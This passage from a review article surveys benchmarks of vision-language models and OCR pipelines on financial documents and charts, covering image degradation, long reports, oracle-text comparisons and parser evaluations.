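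The correct history not only prevents such errors but also supplies part of the solution. A model that is given the €500 only needs to find the fee for the other share class, so the second question is easier than it would be on its own. The drop therefore combines the harm from wrong answers with the loss of this help. A third run, with the earlier answers removed and each question rewritten to stand alone, would help to separate the two effects.

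The paper concludes that larger models offer no protection against errors that build up, because all six models scored between 46% and 59%. But 65 multiple-choice questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. The highest and lowest scores differ by only eight questions, and if each turn counts as a question, the 65 come from only about 7 to 13 dialogues. The models also had to answer briefly, without explanation, even though these questions need calculation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12 points on ChartQAPro when it could work in steps, so some of the early mistakes in these dialogues might have been avoidable.

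### Long reports and long calculations

FinMMDocR, by Tang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ChartMuseum), has 1,200 questions about documents that average 50.8 pages. Half the questions are in English and half are in Chinese. A typical question requires about five values from the document and six steps of calculation, and 65% of the questions draw on more than one page. The model writes a short Python program to do the arithmetic, and the answer must be within 0.2% of the reference answer.

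One question is how long a company's customers take to pay, on average. The model has to find what customers owed at the end of 2024 (565 million yuan) and 2025 (372 million yuan), and the revenue for 2025 (390.23 million yuan). Dividing the average of the first two figures by revenue and multiplying by 365 gives 438.2 days. If the model misreads 372 as 312, it gets 410.1 days and the answer fails. An answer of 420 days would pass under the 5% tolerance common in chart tests.

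OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first with 58.0%, ahead of Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro with 38.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 37.0%. GPT-4o scored 17.2%. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The paper says that models trail human experts, but its main results include no human score.

Low scores are unsurprising when so many steps have to go right. A model that succeeded 95% of the time at each of 11 independent steps would answer 57% of questions correctly. Real steps aren't independent, but accuracy does fall when questions require more values. Accuracy for o4-mini-high fell from 63.9% on questions that needed up to four values to 51.5% on those that needed more, and GPT-4o's fell from 26.4% to 6.9%. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from o4-mini-high, 78 involved a failure to find or extract the right information and five involved a calculation error, though one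 answer could contain several kinds of error.

The researchers tested ten models both with page images and with text from Tesseract, an OCR program. Nine did better with the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 53.8% with text and 27.4% with images. Only o4-mini-high did better with images, scoring 58.0% against 47.9% with text. The researchers had to merge pages to fit the models' limits, and they reduced the resolution for some, so the results don't show that the other nine models read pages badly. Many of the models may have been unable to handle 50 pages of images at once.

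Search tools that compared the question with pictures of the pages were better at finding the relevant pages than tools that used only text. The best image-based tool, ColQwen2.5, also did better on its own than as part of any of five more elaborate agent systems, which took longer and tended to carry early mistakes into later steps.

### What a right answer proves

A model that answers a chart question correctly may have only read the labels, without understanding the rest of the chart. To measure how often the printed text is enough, Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy all of it from each chart before seeing the question, and told it not to estimate any values from bars or lines. The model then answered from its notes, without the image.

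| Benchmark | Copied text only | Chart image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChartQA | 74.1% | 87.4% |
| ChartMuseum | 15.2% | 61.3% |

On ChartQA, the model kept about 85% of its score when it answered without seeing the bars or lines. A high score there mainly shows that a model can read printed text and use it sensibly. This skill is useful for financial reports, which often print values on their charts, but the score doesn't show that the model could answer questions about charts without printed values.

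A stricter test removes the text as well. For CharXiv, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the questions and asked it to guess. It got 10.8% of the reasoning questions right, compared with 47.1% when it saw the charts. The average conceals large differences between types of question:

| Type of answer (reasoning questions) | Without the chart | With the chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text printed in the chart | 4.3% | 50.0% |
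| Other text | 39.4% | 61.6% |
| Number printed in the chart | 5.6% | 47.8% |
| Other number | 16.2% | 34.5% |

When the answer was a phrase that need not appear in the chart, guessing alone scored almost two-thirds as high as GPT-4o did with the image. Such answers often come from a small set of possibilities. Answers to the questions about printed text and numbers are much harder to guess, so correct ones are better evidence that the model used the chart.

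GPT-4o guessed 19.9% of the descriptive questions correctly. A quarter of these questions are about something that isn't in the chart, so a model that always replied that the information was missing would score about 25%.

Guessing also affects scores in SCRIBE FINANCE. Nearly half of its table questions are yes/no or true/false, compared with about a quarter of its chart questions. Random guesses on these questions alone would score about 25% across all table questions and 13% across all chart questions. If Qwen3-VL-32B guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it answered about 81% of table questions and 56% of chart questions correctly without guessing, so the gap between tables and charts remains after correcting for guessing.

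Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. ChartMuseum requires each question to have at least four possible answers, which limits lucky guesses. But one question asks which US city has the highest rent as a fraction of income, and many people would answer New York, correctly, without seeing the chart. Another asks for the median number of episodes in the first nine seasons of *The Simpsons*, which a model could work out from memory. The low score with copied text suggests that such questions are uncommon in ChartMuseum. For financial reports, the risk is greatest with large listed companies, because models may have trained on news articles and databases that include their results.

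Invented documents avoid this problem, because a model can't have learned the income of a person who doesn't exist. For *FCMBench*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) created fictional loan applicants, printed their bank statements, identity cards and other papers, and photographed them. The best of 28 models, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 65.2 on questions about these photographs. A model can still guess whether two documents belong to the same applicant, so tests with invented documents also need to be run without the images.

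## Experiments that change the image and keep the content

Removing the image shows whether a model needed it. A milder experiment degrades the image and changes nothing else. Suppose someone prints the Harrow Mills balance sheet and photographs it under a desk lamp. The printed total and the reference answer are both still 4,980. If a model reads 4,980 from the original file but 4,960 from the photograph, the photograph is the obvious cause. Over many pages, the difference between the average scores on the originals and the photographs measures how much poor image quality lowers performance.

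Sorting existing scans by quality is a weaker test. In a collection such as the one in TreasuryQA Bench, the worst scans may also be the oldest documents and have unfamiliar tables, so either the scan quality or the tables could explain a lower score.

### Clean pages, damaged copies and photographs

PureDocBench, the benchmark in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, makes this comparison for 1,475 pages and 58 models. Language models wrote the pages as HTML, on subjects from invoices to medical records, and people discarded those with broken layouts or repetitive content. The reference comes from the same HTML, with human checks. Each page exists in three versions:

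- Clean, which is the page as a web browser displays it.
- Digital, where software adds one of ten kinds of moderate damage, such as yellowed paper, fax artefacts, repeated photocopying or uneven lighting.
- Real, which is a phone photo of a printout, a phone photo of a photocopy, a photo of a screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media.

On the OmniDocBench composite score, the average model gets 68.8 on Clean pages, 3.34 points less on Digital pages and 11.61 points less on Real pages. A developer who tested a parser only on simulated damage as strong as that in the Digital pages would greatly overestimate how well it handles phone photos.

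| Model | Type | Clean | Digital | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeleOCR | Specialist | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General | 80.5 | 78.9 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | Specialist | 79.6 | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialist | 75.9 | 71.8 | 62.6 |
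| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Specialist | 64.5 | 59.3 | 54.2 |

Each condition has a different leader. TeleOCR leads by four points on Clean pages but falls to eighth on Real ones, GLM-5.3-Flash leads on Digital pages, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rises from sixth on Clean pages to first on Real ones. The top three on Real pages are within a point of one another, so their exact order matters little. TeleOCR's 18-point drop matters much more to someone who processes photographed receipts.

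The 212 finance pages show the same reversal. TeleOCR's table score drops from 92.7 on Clean pages to 75.2 on Real ones, while GLM-5.3-Flash's drops only from 87.5 to 81.0. The composite score is less useful for these pages because it includes formula scores. Qwen3.5-122B's formula score rises from 34 to 54 on the worse images, probably because finance pages contain so few formulas that a handful can move the average.

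### Why general models lose less

General VLMs score 1.8 points lower on Digital pages than on Clean ones, and 9.3 points lower on Real ones. End-to-end specialist parsers lose 4.1 and 13.0 points, and pipeline parsers lose 5.2 and 14.2. All three groups average between 67 and 70 on Clean pages, so their Clean scores don't explain why the parsers lose more.

General models may have an advantage over specialists partly because many specialists are small. Within the Qwen3.5 family of general models, the version with 0.8 billion parameters loses 12.8 points on Real pages, the one with 4 billion loses 10.0 and the one with 27 billion loses 6.2. Versions larger than that do no better. Three specialists with 4 billion parameters (WeVisDoc-4B, FD-RL and Logics-Parsing-v2) lose between 8.7 and 11.3 points, much like the general model of the same size. The advantage of general models may therefore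 come as much from their size as from their broader training.

Legibility can't explain some results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored two points higher on Real pages than on Clean ones, and nine points higher on the academic pages. A photograph can't contain more readable text than the original, so something else must have lowered the Clean score, perhaps incomplete output or a formatting problem. Claude Opus 5 lost ten points on Digital pages but only eight on Real ones, although Real pages are much harder for nearly every other model. The design controls the content of the page but not how the model's behaviour varies between runs. Repeated runs would show how much of a small loss comes from the image.

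Reviewers found that 83 of the Real images (5.6%) are unreadable to people too, most of them long pages shrunk to fit into one picture. Leaving these out raises the Real scores of the 51 models in that analysis by 2.3 points on average and hardly changes the rankings. The 2.3 points can't simply be subtracted from the loss of 11.6, because the Clean scores still include the same 83 pages, and long pages may be harder even when they are sharp. A fair comparison would leave them out of both sets.

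### Whether generated pages resemble real ones

Generated pages, like the invented loan papers in FCMBench, can't have been in a model's training data. Their reference should also contain fewer errors than one that people typed from a picture. But a browser produces regular type and straight lines, while the type in a Treasury table from 1945 could be faint and uneven before anyone scanned it. The paper also acknowledges that its pages include little handwriting and few historical book styles.

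The *loss* in score depends less on realism than the score itself does, because all three versions of a page share its peculiarities. But the loss could still be misleading. Prose written by a language model is likely to be predictable, so a general VLM may be able to guess a blurred word from its neighbours. That would help general models most on the damaged pages. Comparing losses on ordinary sentences with losses on reference numbers, which nobody can guess, would test this.

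Repeating the experiment with real documents would be another check. According to *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, Real5-OmniDocBench contains all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench recaptured under five physical conditions, and MDPBench has three photographs of each of its 850 pages. If general models also lose less on those pages, predictable text is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Which kinds of damage do most harm

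PureDocBench gives each page only one kind of simulated damage, so its averages don't show which kind is worst. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared 18 kinds of damage in a pilot study with six models and 100 questions. The researchers adjusted the strength of each kind so that all 18 changed the images by about the same amount, according to a standard measure of visual similarity.

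Distortions that change the shapes of letters did the most harm. On average, the models lost 46% of their accuracy when the image was pixelated and 45% when it was blurred as if seen through textured glass. They lost 31% with warping, 29% with motion blur and 14% with a slight rotation. Lower contrast and fog each reduced accuracy by only 4%, so a grey, washed-out scan may be less of a problem than one that looks brighter but is slightly out of focus.

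For the main test, Cheng and colleagues chose glass blur, motion blur, warping, colour shift and snow, each at three strengths. Snow is an odd choice for documents, but they say that they did not aim to simulate real damage. They tested 18 systems on 812 questions. Of these, 482 concern documents, receipts, street signs and similar images, and 330 concern charts, tables and geometry diagrams. For each of the 15 conditions they calculated:

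retention = accuracy on the damaged images / accuracy on the clean images

The average over the 15 conditions hides the largest drops in retention. Across all the systems, average retention is about 94% for the document-like images and 91% for the charts, tables and diagrams. In each system's worst condition, retention is 83% for the document-like images and 68% for the charts, tables and diagrams. The table shows some of the results for charts, tables and diagrams.

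| System | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst retention | Accuracy in the worst condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 98% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 88% | 72% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 89% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 93% | 76% | 38% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 text, then GPT-5.1 | 26.4% | 98% | 81% | 21% |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is the most accurate on clean images but falls well behind Gemini 3 Flash in the worst condition. Retention can mislead when reported alone. The system in the last row keeps 98% of its accuracy on average, but its accuracy was low to begin with because the OCR text left out much of what the questions needed.

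Retention can also fall even when a model's accuracy on poor images improves. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to reason step by step, its worst retention on charts, tables and diagrams fell from 63% to 59%. But its accuracy on clean images rose from 49% to 76%, so its accuracy in the worst condition rose from about 31% to 45%.

Colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue parts of the image a few pixels apart, is one of the main reasons models do worse on charts and tables. With the shift at full strength, several models lost over 40% of their accuracy on that group. Cheng and colleagues suggest that charts and tables depend on fine visual details. A damaged word is also easier to restore than a damaged number, and two lines on a chart may differ only in colour.

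The two groups' questions come from different datasets, so comparing the groups is less controlled than comparing clean and damaged images. Image size might also matter, because the study set the distortions in pixels, and a shift of five pixels does more harm to a small chart than to a large scan. Guessing makes all the losses look smaller than they are, because damage can't affect an answer that doesn't depend on the image. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without any image.

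Real images often have several faults at once. In a small test with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Most other pairs came closer to the sum, so the harm from a combination is hard to predict from the harm each fault does alone.

### Long documents and the position of the answer

Even a sharp image can be hard to use if it is one of 50. For *SynthDocBench*, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) generated 200 illustrated reports of 24 to 91 pages and 1,788 questions about them. The pipeline that draws each chart also stores its data, from which the reference answers are taken. The reports vary in length, number of charts and layout. Layouts partly match the topic, but the pipeline picks 40% of them at random so that a model can't infer one from the other. GPT-5 grades the answers.

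One experiment by Verma and colleagues changes only how the pages of each report are packed into images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 36.9% of the questions correctly with one page per image, 72.5% with five pages in a vertical strip, and 79.2% with ten. GPT-4o stayed between 35% and 40% throughout. They conclude that context from several pages is essential. But the reports were the same each time, so a likelier explanation is that Gemini, or the service that runs it, handles 50 separate images poorly. A test that used only one page per image would have made Gemini look poor at long documents.

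Resolution mattered much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.6% at 72 dots per inch, 72.5% at 144 and 68.3% at 216. The sharpest setting did no better than the coarsest because its images needed heavier compression to stay under the size limit.

The effect of the answer's position is harder to study because each report has different charts at the beginning, middle and end. The table shows accuracy on chart questions by the chart's position in the report.

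| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4% | 57.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.4% | 13.5% | 18.8% |

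The middle third is the hardest for five of the eight models. But each third has only about 180 to 240 questions, so for most of the models a difference of less than nine or ten points could easily be chance. Qwen3.5-VL-122B's 18.5-point drop exceeds that margin, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's decline from the first third to the last narrowly exceeds it. Even these drops could partly reflect harder charts in some places. Moving the same chart and its question to different pages of the same report would show whether position itself matters.

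The abstract also describes a sharp decline with document length, but the paper's analysis breaks the results down by difficulty, question type and position, not by length. The claim about length therefore has much weaker support than the one about position.

### Invented values for unreadable text

PureDocBench has several examples in which a model read the clean page correctly but gave a plausible wrong value for the damaged one. On a compressed screenshot, a model read a subscription price of $99–499 a month as $39–99. On a hotel dashboard with uneven lighting, Gemini 3.1 Pro read revenue growth of +11% as 112%. A reader without the original couldn't tell from either output that the value was wrong.

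Models also make such errors on good images. On a clean image of a bill of lading, a shipping document, the parser GLM-OCR changed a total of $426,370 to $420,370. It copied the same amount correctly where the document spelled it out in words, so a program comparing the two would have caught the mistake. Verma and colleagues found that the most common failure on SynthDocBench's sharp but crowded charts was a plausible value that did not appear in the chart's data. Without printed labels, though, it is hard to tell a made-up value from a bad estimate.

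These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The 83 unreadable images in PureDocBench would be good for measuring how often it happens, since any specific figure a model reports from an illegible passage must be a guess.

### Whether the question fits the image

A related experiment changes the image or the question so that no correct answer is possible. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) built 1,600 such tasks from pictures in existing datasets. In some, text that the question depends on is blurred or hidden. In others, the image is intact but the question mentions something that isn't there, contradicts a printed figure or leaves out information needed for the calculation. Another 200 tasks can be answered and are included to catch models that refuse too often.

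A model passes an impossible task if it refuses, or if it points out or corrects the problem before going on. The researchers ran every task twice, once as an ordinary question and once with an instruction to check first whether the task was possible.

| Model | Spots the problem, no instruction | Spots the problem, told to check | Also gives the right reason, told to check | Refuses a valid task, told to check |
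| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.1% | 85.4% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% | 61.5% | 7.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 25.3% | 96.3% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.8% | 89.1% | 80.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 81.3% | 67.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 84.4% | 76.9% | 9.5% |

Without the instruction, even the best model missed half of the problems. GPT-5 missed 85% of them but found most of them once it had to look, so it was mainly failing to check for problems rather than unable to see them. Newer models may check more readily. The percentages combine all the kinds of impossible task, so they don't show how often models invent values for blurred text. Zhou and colleagues did find that hidden text was one of the harder problems to diagnose, while a question from the wrong subject area was one of the easier ones.

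A language model that receives only OCR text can't detect some of these problems. If a stamp covers the total on an invoice, the transcript may omit the total or contain a wrong one, with no sign of the stamp. The better of two systems that used only OCR text detected 70% of the problems when told to check and gave the right reason for 54%. The strongest models that received the image gave the right reason for about 80%.

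GPT-4o also graded the responses. It agreed with human judges on 86% of decisions about whether a model had spotted the problem, so gaps of a few points between models are unreliable. But the instruction makes far too large a difference for grading errors to explain.

The instruction also makes the model refuse valid questions, which matters because most questions in an ordinary office have an answer. Suppose GPT-4o receives 1,000 questions, of which 20 are impossible to answer. At the rates in the study, it would catch about 4 of the 20 without the instruction and wrongly refuse about 5 of the others. With the instruction, it would catch 16 but refuse about 150 valid questions. With a milder instruction, to check only if necessary, it would catch 12 and refuse about 25. A bookkeeper may accept 25 unnecessary checks in exchange for eight fewer invented figures, but few people would keep using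 a system that refused 150 reasonable requests.

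## Experiments that separate reading errors from reasoning errors

To find out how many of a model's errors on a clear image come from reading, a researcher can ask the same question again and replace the image with oracle text, a correct transcription of the page. Experiments with damaged images don't show this, because they measure how much accuracy drops when the image is worse.

### Asking the same question three ways

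In the full experiment, the model answers each question once from the page image, once from OCR text and once from oracle text. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about Harrow Mills's accounts and gets 70 right from the images, 74 from OCR text and 85 from oracle text. The difference between 74 and 85 estimates how many correct answers are lost to OCR errors, and the difference between 70 and 85 estimates how many are lost when the model reads the images directly. The other 15 answers are marked wrong even with oracle text. The model may have picked the wrong row or done the wrong sum, or it may have been right and the reference wrong.

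Comparing the results question by question also helps. A net gain of 11 could mean that oracle text corrected 14 answers and made three others wrong. Those three are worth checking, because the typed text may have left out something that the picture showed.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the two text conditions on a large scale. Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages from textbooks, contracts, financial reports and other documents. It tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Expert annotators corrected a machine transcription of every page to produce the oracle text.

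The table shows F1 scores for word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. In all but the last column, the language model received the text of the correct page, so search did not affect the scores.

| Source of the text | Edit distance | All questions | Tables | Charts | All questions, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle text | – | 43.9 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 36.1 |
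| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 27.0 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 35.9 | 37.8 | 10.9 | 29.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.28 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 8.5 | 24.6 |

The best transcription scored 5 points (14%) below oracle text with search, and 6.4 points below with the right page supplied. Much of the loss came from charts, where the best transcription scored more than 13 points below oracle text, compared with about 4 points for tables. MinerU and Marker did far worse on charts because they don't extract chart data.

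Search was at least as big a problem as reading. Even with oracle text, the score fell by 7.8 points when the system had to find the passage itself. OCR errors also make search harder, since a query for a company's name may miss a page where the OCR misspelled it.

Edit distance predicted these results poorly. GOT, Marker and InternVL2.5 have almost the same edit distance, but answers based on GOT's text scored 8 points lower than answers based on text from the other two.

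Reasoning errors don't account for all of the 56 points still missing with oracle text. Scoring by word overlap penalises full sentences. If the reference is "48,213", the reply "Revenue was 48,213" scores only 50. The language models that answered were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Faulty questions are probably a minor cause, because the researchers had stronger models answer each question repeatedly from the correct evidence and dropped questions that got too few right answers. That filter also removed some questions that are hard to reason about, so the benchmark can't measure how often a strong model fails at reasoning.

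### What correct text leaves out

Oracle text can change a page's layout and format as well as correct its characters. If someone types the Harrow Mills balance sheet as one long line, every digit is right but the model has to work out which year each figure belongs to. Its score might fall, and a researcher could blame bad reasoning instead of the lost layout. In OHRBench, models answered less well from correct tables written in Markdown than from those written in HTML or LaTeX. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Markdown's inability to merge cells. For search, HTML was the worst of the three.

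The correct transcription of an unlabelled bar chart is a table of values, so whoever wrote it has already measured the bars. If a model does much better with this table than with the chart, part of the gain comes from no longer having to estimate values from the axis, which some researchers count as reasoning rather than reading.

The two kinds of error also interact, because a reading error lowers the score only if the system would otherwise have reasoned correctly. A system that read the necessary figures correctly 90% of the time, and reasoned correctly from them 50% of the time, would answer 45% of questions correctly, and perfect reading would add 5 points. If the same system reasoned correctly 95% of the time, it would score 85.5%, and perfect reading would add 9.5 points.

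A stronger model can also repair some misreadings, for instance by checking a total against the lines above it. OHRBench provides some evidence of this. When the researchers ran OCR on badly degraded pages, the share of questions answered correctly despite an OCR error was 3.5 percentage points higher for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 than for the 7-billion version. When they disturbed only the formatting, the difference was 9.4 points. Good reasoning evidently makes up for messy formatting more easily than for wrong characters, which may leave the model nothing to reconstruct the value from.

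In the same experiments, most systems lost nearly half their score once wrong characters affected the evidence for more than 60% of the questions. Formatting changes barely affected scores on questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, they lowered answering scores by at most 9.1% and search scores by at most 12.7%. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) cites another dataset, MultiOCR-QA, on which character errors significantly lowered the accuracy of answers. A developer with limited time should therefore fix misread characters before tidying the Markdown.

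### How reading errors compound

A small error rate per figure can ruin a long calculation. If a model reads each figure correctly 98% of the time and a calculation needs 12 figures, the chance that all 12 are right is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

Suppose each answer depends on 12 figures, and a model reads each figure correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. More than a fifth of the answers would start from at least one wrong figure, even if the reasoning were perfect. With 99% accuracy per figure, the model would read all 12 correctly 89% of the time. To get all 12 right 95% of the time, it would need to read about 99.6% of figures correctly.

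The 78% estimate assumes that errors are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, because a faint scan or a shifted heading can spoil a whole table and leave the next one intact. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more calculations free of errors, so 78% is more likely to be too low than too high.

*RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes figures that allow a rough check of whether errors cluster in the same questions. Its 1,356 questions ask for 3,742 values, or about 2.8 each. With text from Azure Document Intelligence, 89.1% of the values were right. If the errors were independent, about 73% of the questions would have every value right, but the actual share was 79.6%. With text from AWS Textract, 70.7% of the values were right, and the share of questions with every value right was 54.0%, compared with about 38% if the errors were independent. Part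 of the difference is because some questions ask for more values than others, but clustering probably contributes too.

### Judging parsers by later answers

RealDocBench reverses the oracle-text experiment by varying the parser that reads the documents while keeping the model that answers the questions fixed. Each parser transcribes 581 mortgage, financial, shipping and medical documents without seeing the questions. Gemini 3 Flash then answers every question using each parser's transcriptions. A typical question asks for the car insurance premium in one row of a table of earlier policies. A program compares the answers with the reference values, ignoring harmless differences in notation such as "$1,234" and "1234".

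| Parser | Values right | Questions with every value right | Financial documents, values right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend Performance v2 | 96.0% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| LlamaParse Agentic | 92.2% | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Reducto Agentic | 91.4% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 89.1% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| AWS Textract | 70.7% | 54.0% | 68.4% |

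Since the same model answers throughout, the differences must come from the transcriptions. These differences can be much larger than the gaps between transcription scores. Azure and Textract were less than two points apart on tables in the original ParseBench results but are 18 points apart here. The documents and settings differ, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other, but a buyer who looked only at the ParseBench table scores would have expected Azure and Textract to perform similarly here.

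RealDocBench has no oracle text, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors come from Gemini 3 Flash. Even a perfect transcription might score below 100%. The benchmark also favours parsers whose output suits that model, and a different model might handle Textract's format better.

The other reason for caution is that Extend, the company behind the benchmark, sells the parser that came first. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the conflict of interest and have released the data and code, so competitors can check the results. They also ran every system with one fixed prompt and configuration, and expect tuning to improve some scores, especially those of general models. Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking turned off, still came second with 93.0% of values right. *RealDoc-Bench*, Extend's web page about the benchmark (Kim, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), gives the winning parser a score of 95.7%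 and a price of two cents a page, compared with four cents in the paper.

### OCR text, VLM text or the image itself

The suite from Benkirane and colleagues compares three ways to answer a question. In the first, an OCR service transcribes the page and a language model answers from the text. In the second, a VLM writes the transcription instead. In the third, the VLM answers directly from the image. The table shows the share of replies that contain the reference answer, using figures from the paper's summary of its results.

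| Questions | OCR, then language model | VLM transcription, then language model | VLM with the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocVQA (single pages) | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| InfographicVQA | 0.754 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| DUDE (several pages) | 0.562 | 0.555 | 0.498 |

Page images gave the best results on single pages, and OCR text did on longer documents. Benkirane and colleagues recommend choosing the method accordingly, but the evidence is weak. They used 500 questions from DocVQA and 404 from DUDE, and calculate that samples of 500 can reliably detect differences of seven to nine points. The largest gaps in the table are smaller than that, at 3.2 points on DocVQA and 6.4 on DUDE.

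The order of the methods also depends on the score, and ANLS reverses both findings. The direct method comes last on DocVQA, with 0.63 against 0.84 for OCR and 0.87 for the VLM transcription. On DUDE, averaged over all prompts, it comes first, with 0.38 against 0.29 for OCR and 0.21 for the VLM transcription. The 0.562 for OCR on DUDE comes from a prompt that led to very wordy replies with an ANLS of almost zero, and a long reply has more chances to contain the right string.

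How often the transcription contains the reference answer is a more useful measure. On DocVQA, text from Azure's OCR contained it 87% of the time, and text from the small model GPT-5 nano only 45% of the time. Answers based on GPT-5 nano's own transcription were right 42.5% of the time, but the model was right 87.7% of the time when it had the image and the question together. It could evidently read most of the answers but left many of them out of its transcription. A poor transcription therefore doesn't prove that a model can't read the page, because the model may have stopped early or summarised.

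The models in this study (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are well behind those of late 2026. The results for signs and other writing in photographs are also reported inconsistently. The OCR systems' character error rate is 0.553 in one table, 5.53% in the text and 5.53 (553%) in another table. The last figure is probably right, because an average of 0.553 would be hard to reconcile with the rate of 155.84 that the appendix reports for one group of Chinese images. If so, the best VLM error rate is 73%, not 0.73%, and the results don't show that VLMs had mastered the task.

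### Whether business documents still need OCR

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a company can drop OCR and send its documents straight to a VLM.

*OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, EACL industry track, 2026) tested this at the software company SAP. Models extracted named fields and line items from about 1,000 supply chain and finance documents in many languages. Each model received the document image, text from SAP's own OCR engine with spaces preserving the layout, or both. The table shows F1 scores for eight of the 11 models.

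| Model | Supply chain, image | Supply chain, OCR text | Finance, image | Finance, OCR text | Finance, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.3 | 78.4 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 75.2 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9 | 74.6 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.5 | 76.0 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 77.9 | 68.7 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
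| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 69.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 68.7 | 75.3 | 57.4 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.8 | 72.0 | 56.4 | 68.2 | 69.1 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that powerful models may not need OCR, since images alone did about as well. That holds for the Gemini models, GPT-4o and Nova Pro but clearly not for Pixtral Large or Claude 3 Opus. Gemini 1.5 Pro with images had the highest average, 76.8, but only because of the supply chain documents. On finance documents, it did better with OCR text. A revised prompt later raised its average with images to 78.9, but the researchers didn't revise the prompt for OCR text, so that gain doesn't show which input is better.

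The examples show the typical errors of each method. From an image, a model read the part number KL-840I as KL-8401, and in another part number it replaced Latin letters with Greek ones that look the same. From OCR text, models took a quantity from the wrong row because the text had lost its column alignment. In one case the document printed "002" and the model returned "002", but the reference was "2", so the answers differed only in format. Models made fewer errors overall with images than with OCR text, but they misread more characters. A language model sorted the errors, sometimes poorly. For example, it attributed the KL-8401 error to the model confusing the quantity with the item number.

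The second study seems to suggest the opposite. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 120 scanned documents that customers of the Singapore bank OCBC had submitted for identity and income checks. Their system cleans up the scans, runs OCR, uses the text to find the relevant pages and sends those pages to a small VLM with a tailored prompt. The researchers removed the stages one at a time. The table shows the share of fields extracted correctly with their best combination, PaddleOCR and MiniCPM-o-2.6.

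| Version | All documents | Financial statements | Payslips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 87.3% | 84.0% | 96.9% |
| No image clean-up | 71.0% | 62.8% | 94.9% |
| No page search | 63.3% | 51.9% | 96.4% |
| No tailored prompt | 84.4% | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| Whole document straight to the VLM | 55.4% | 43.9% | 88.7% |

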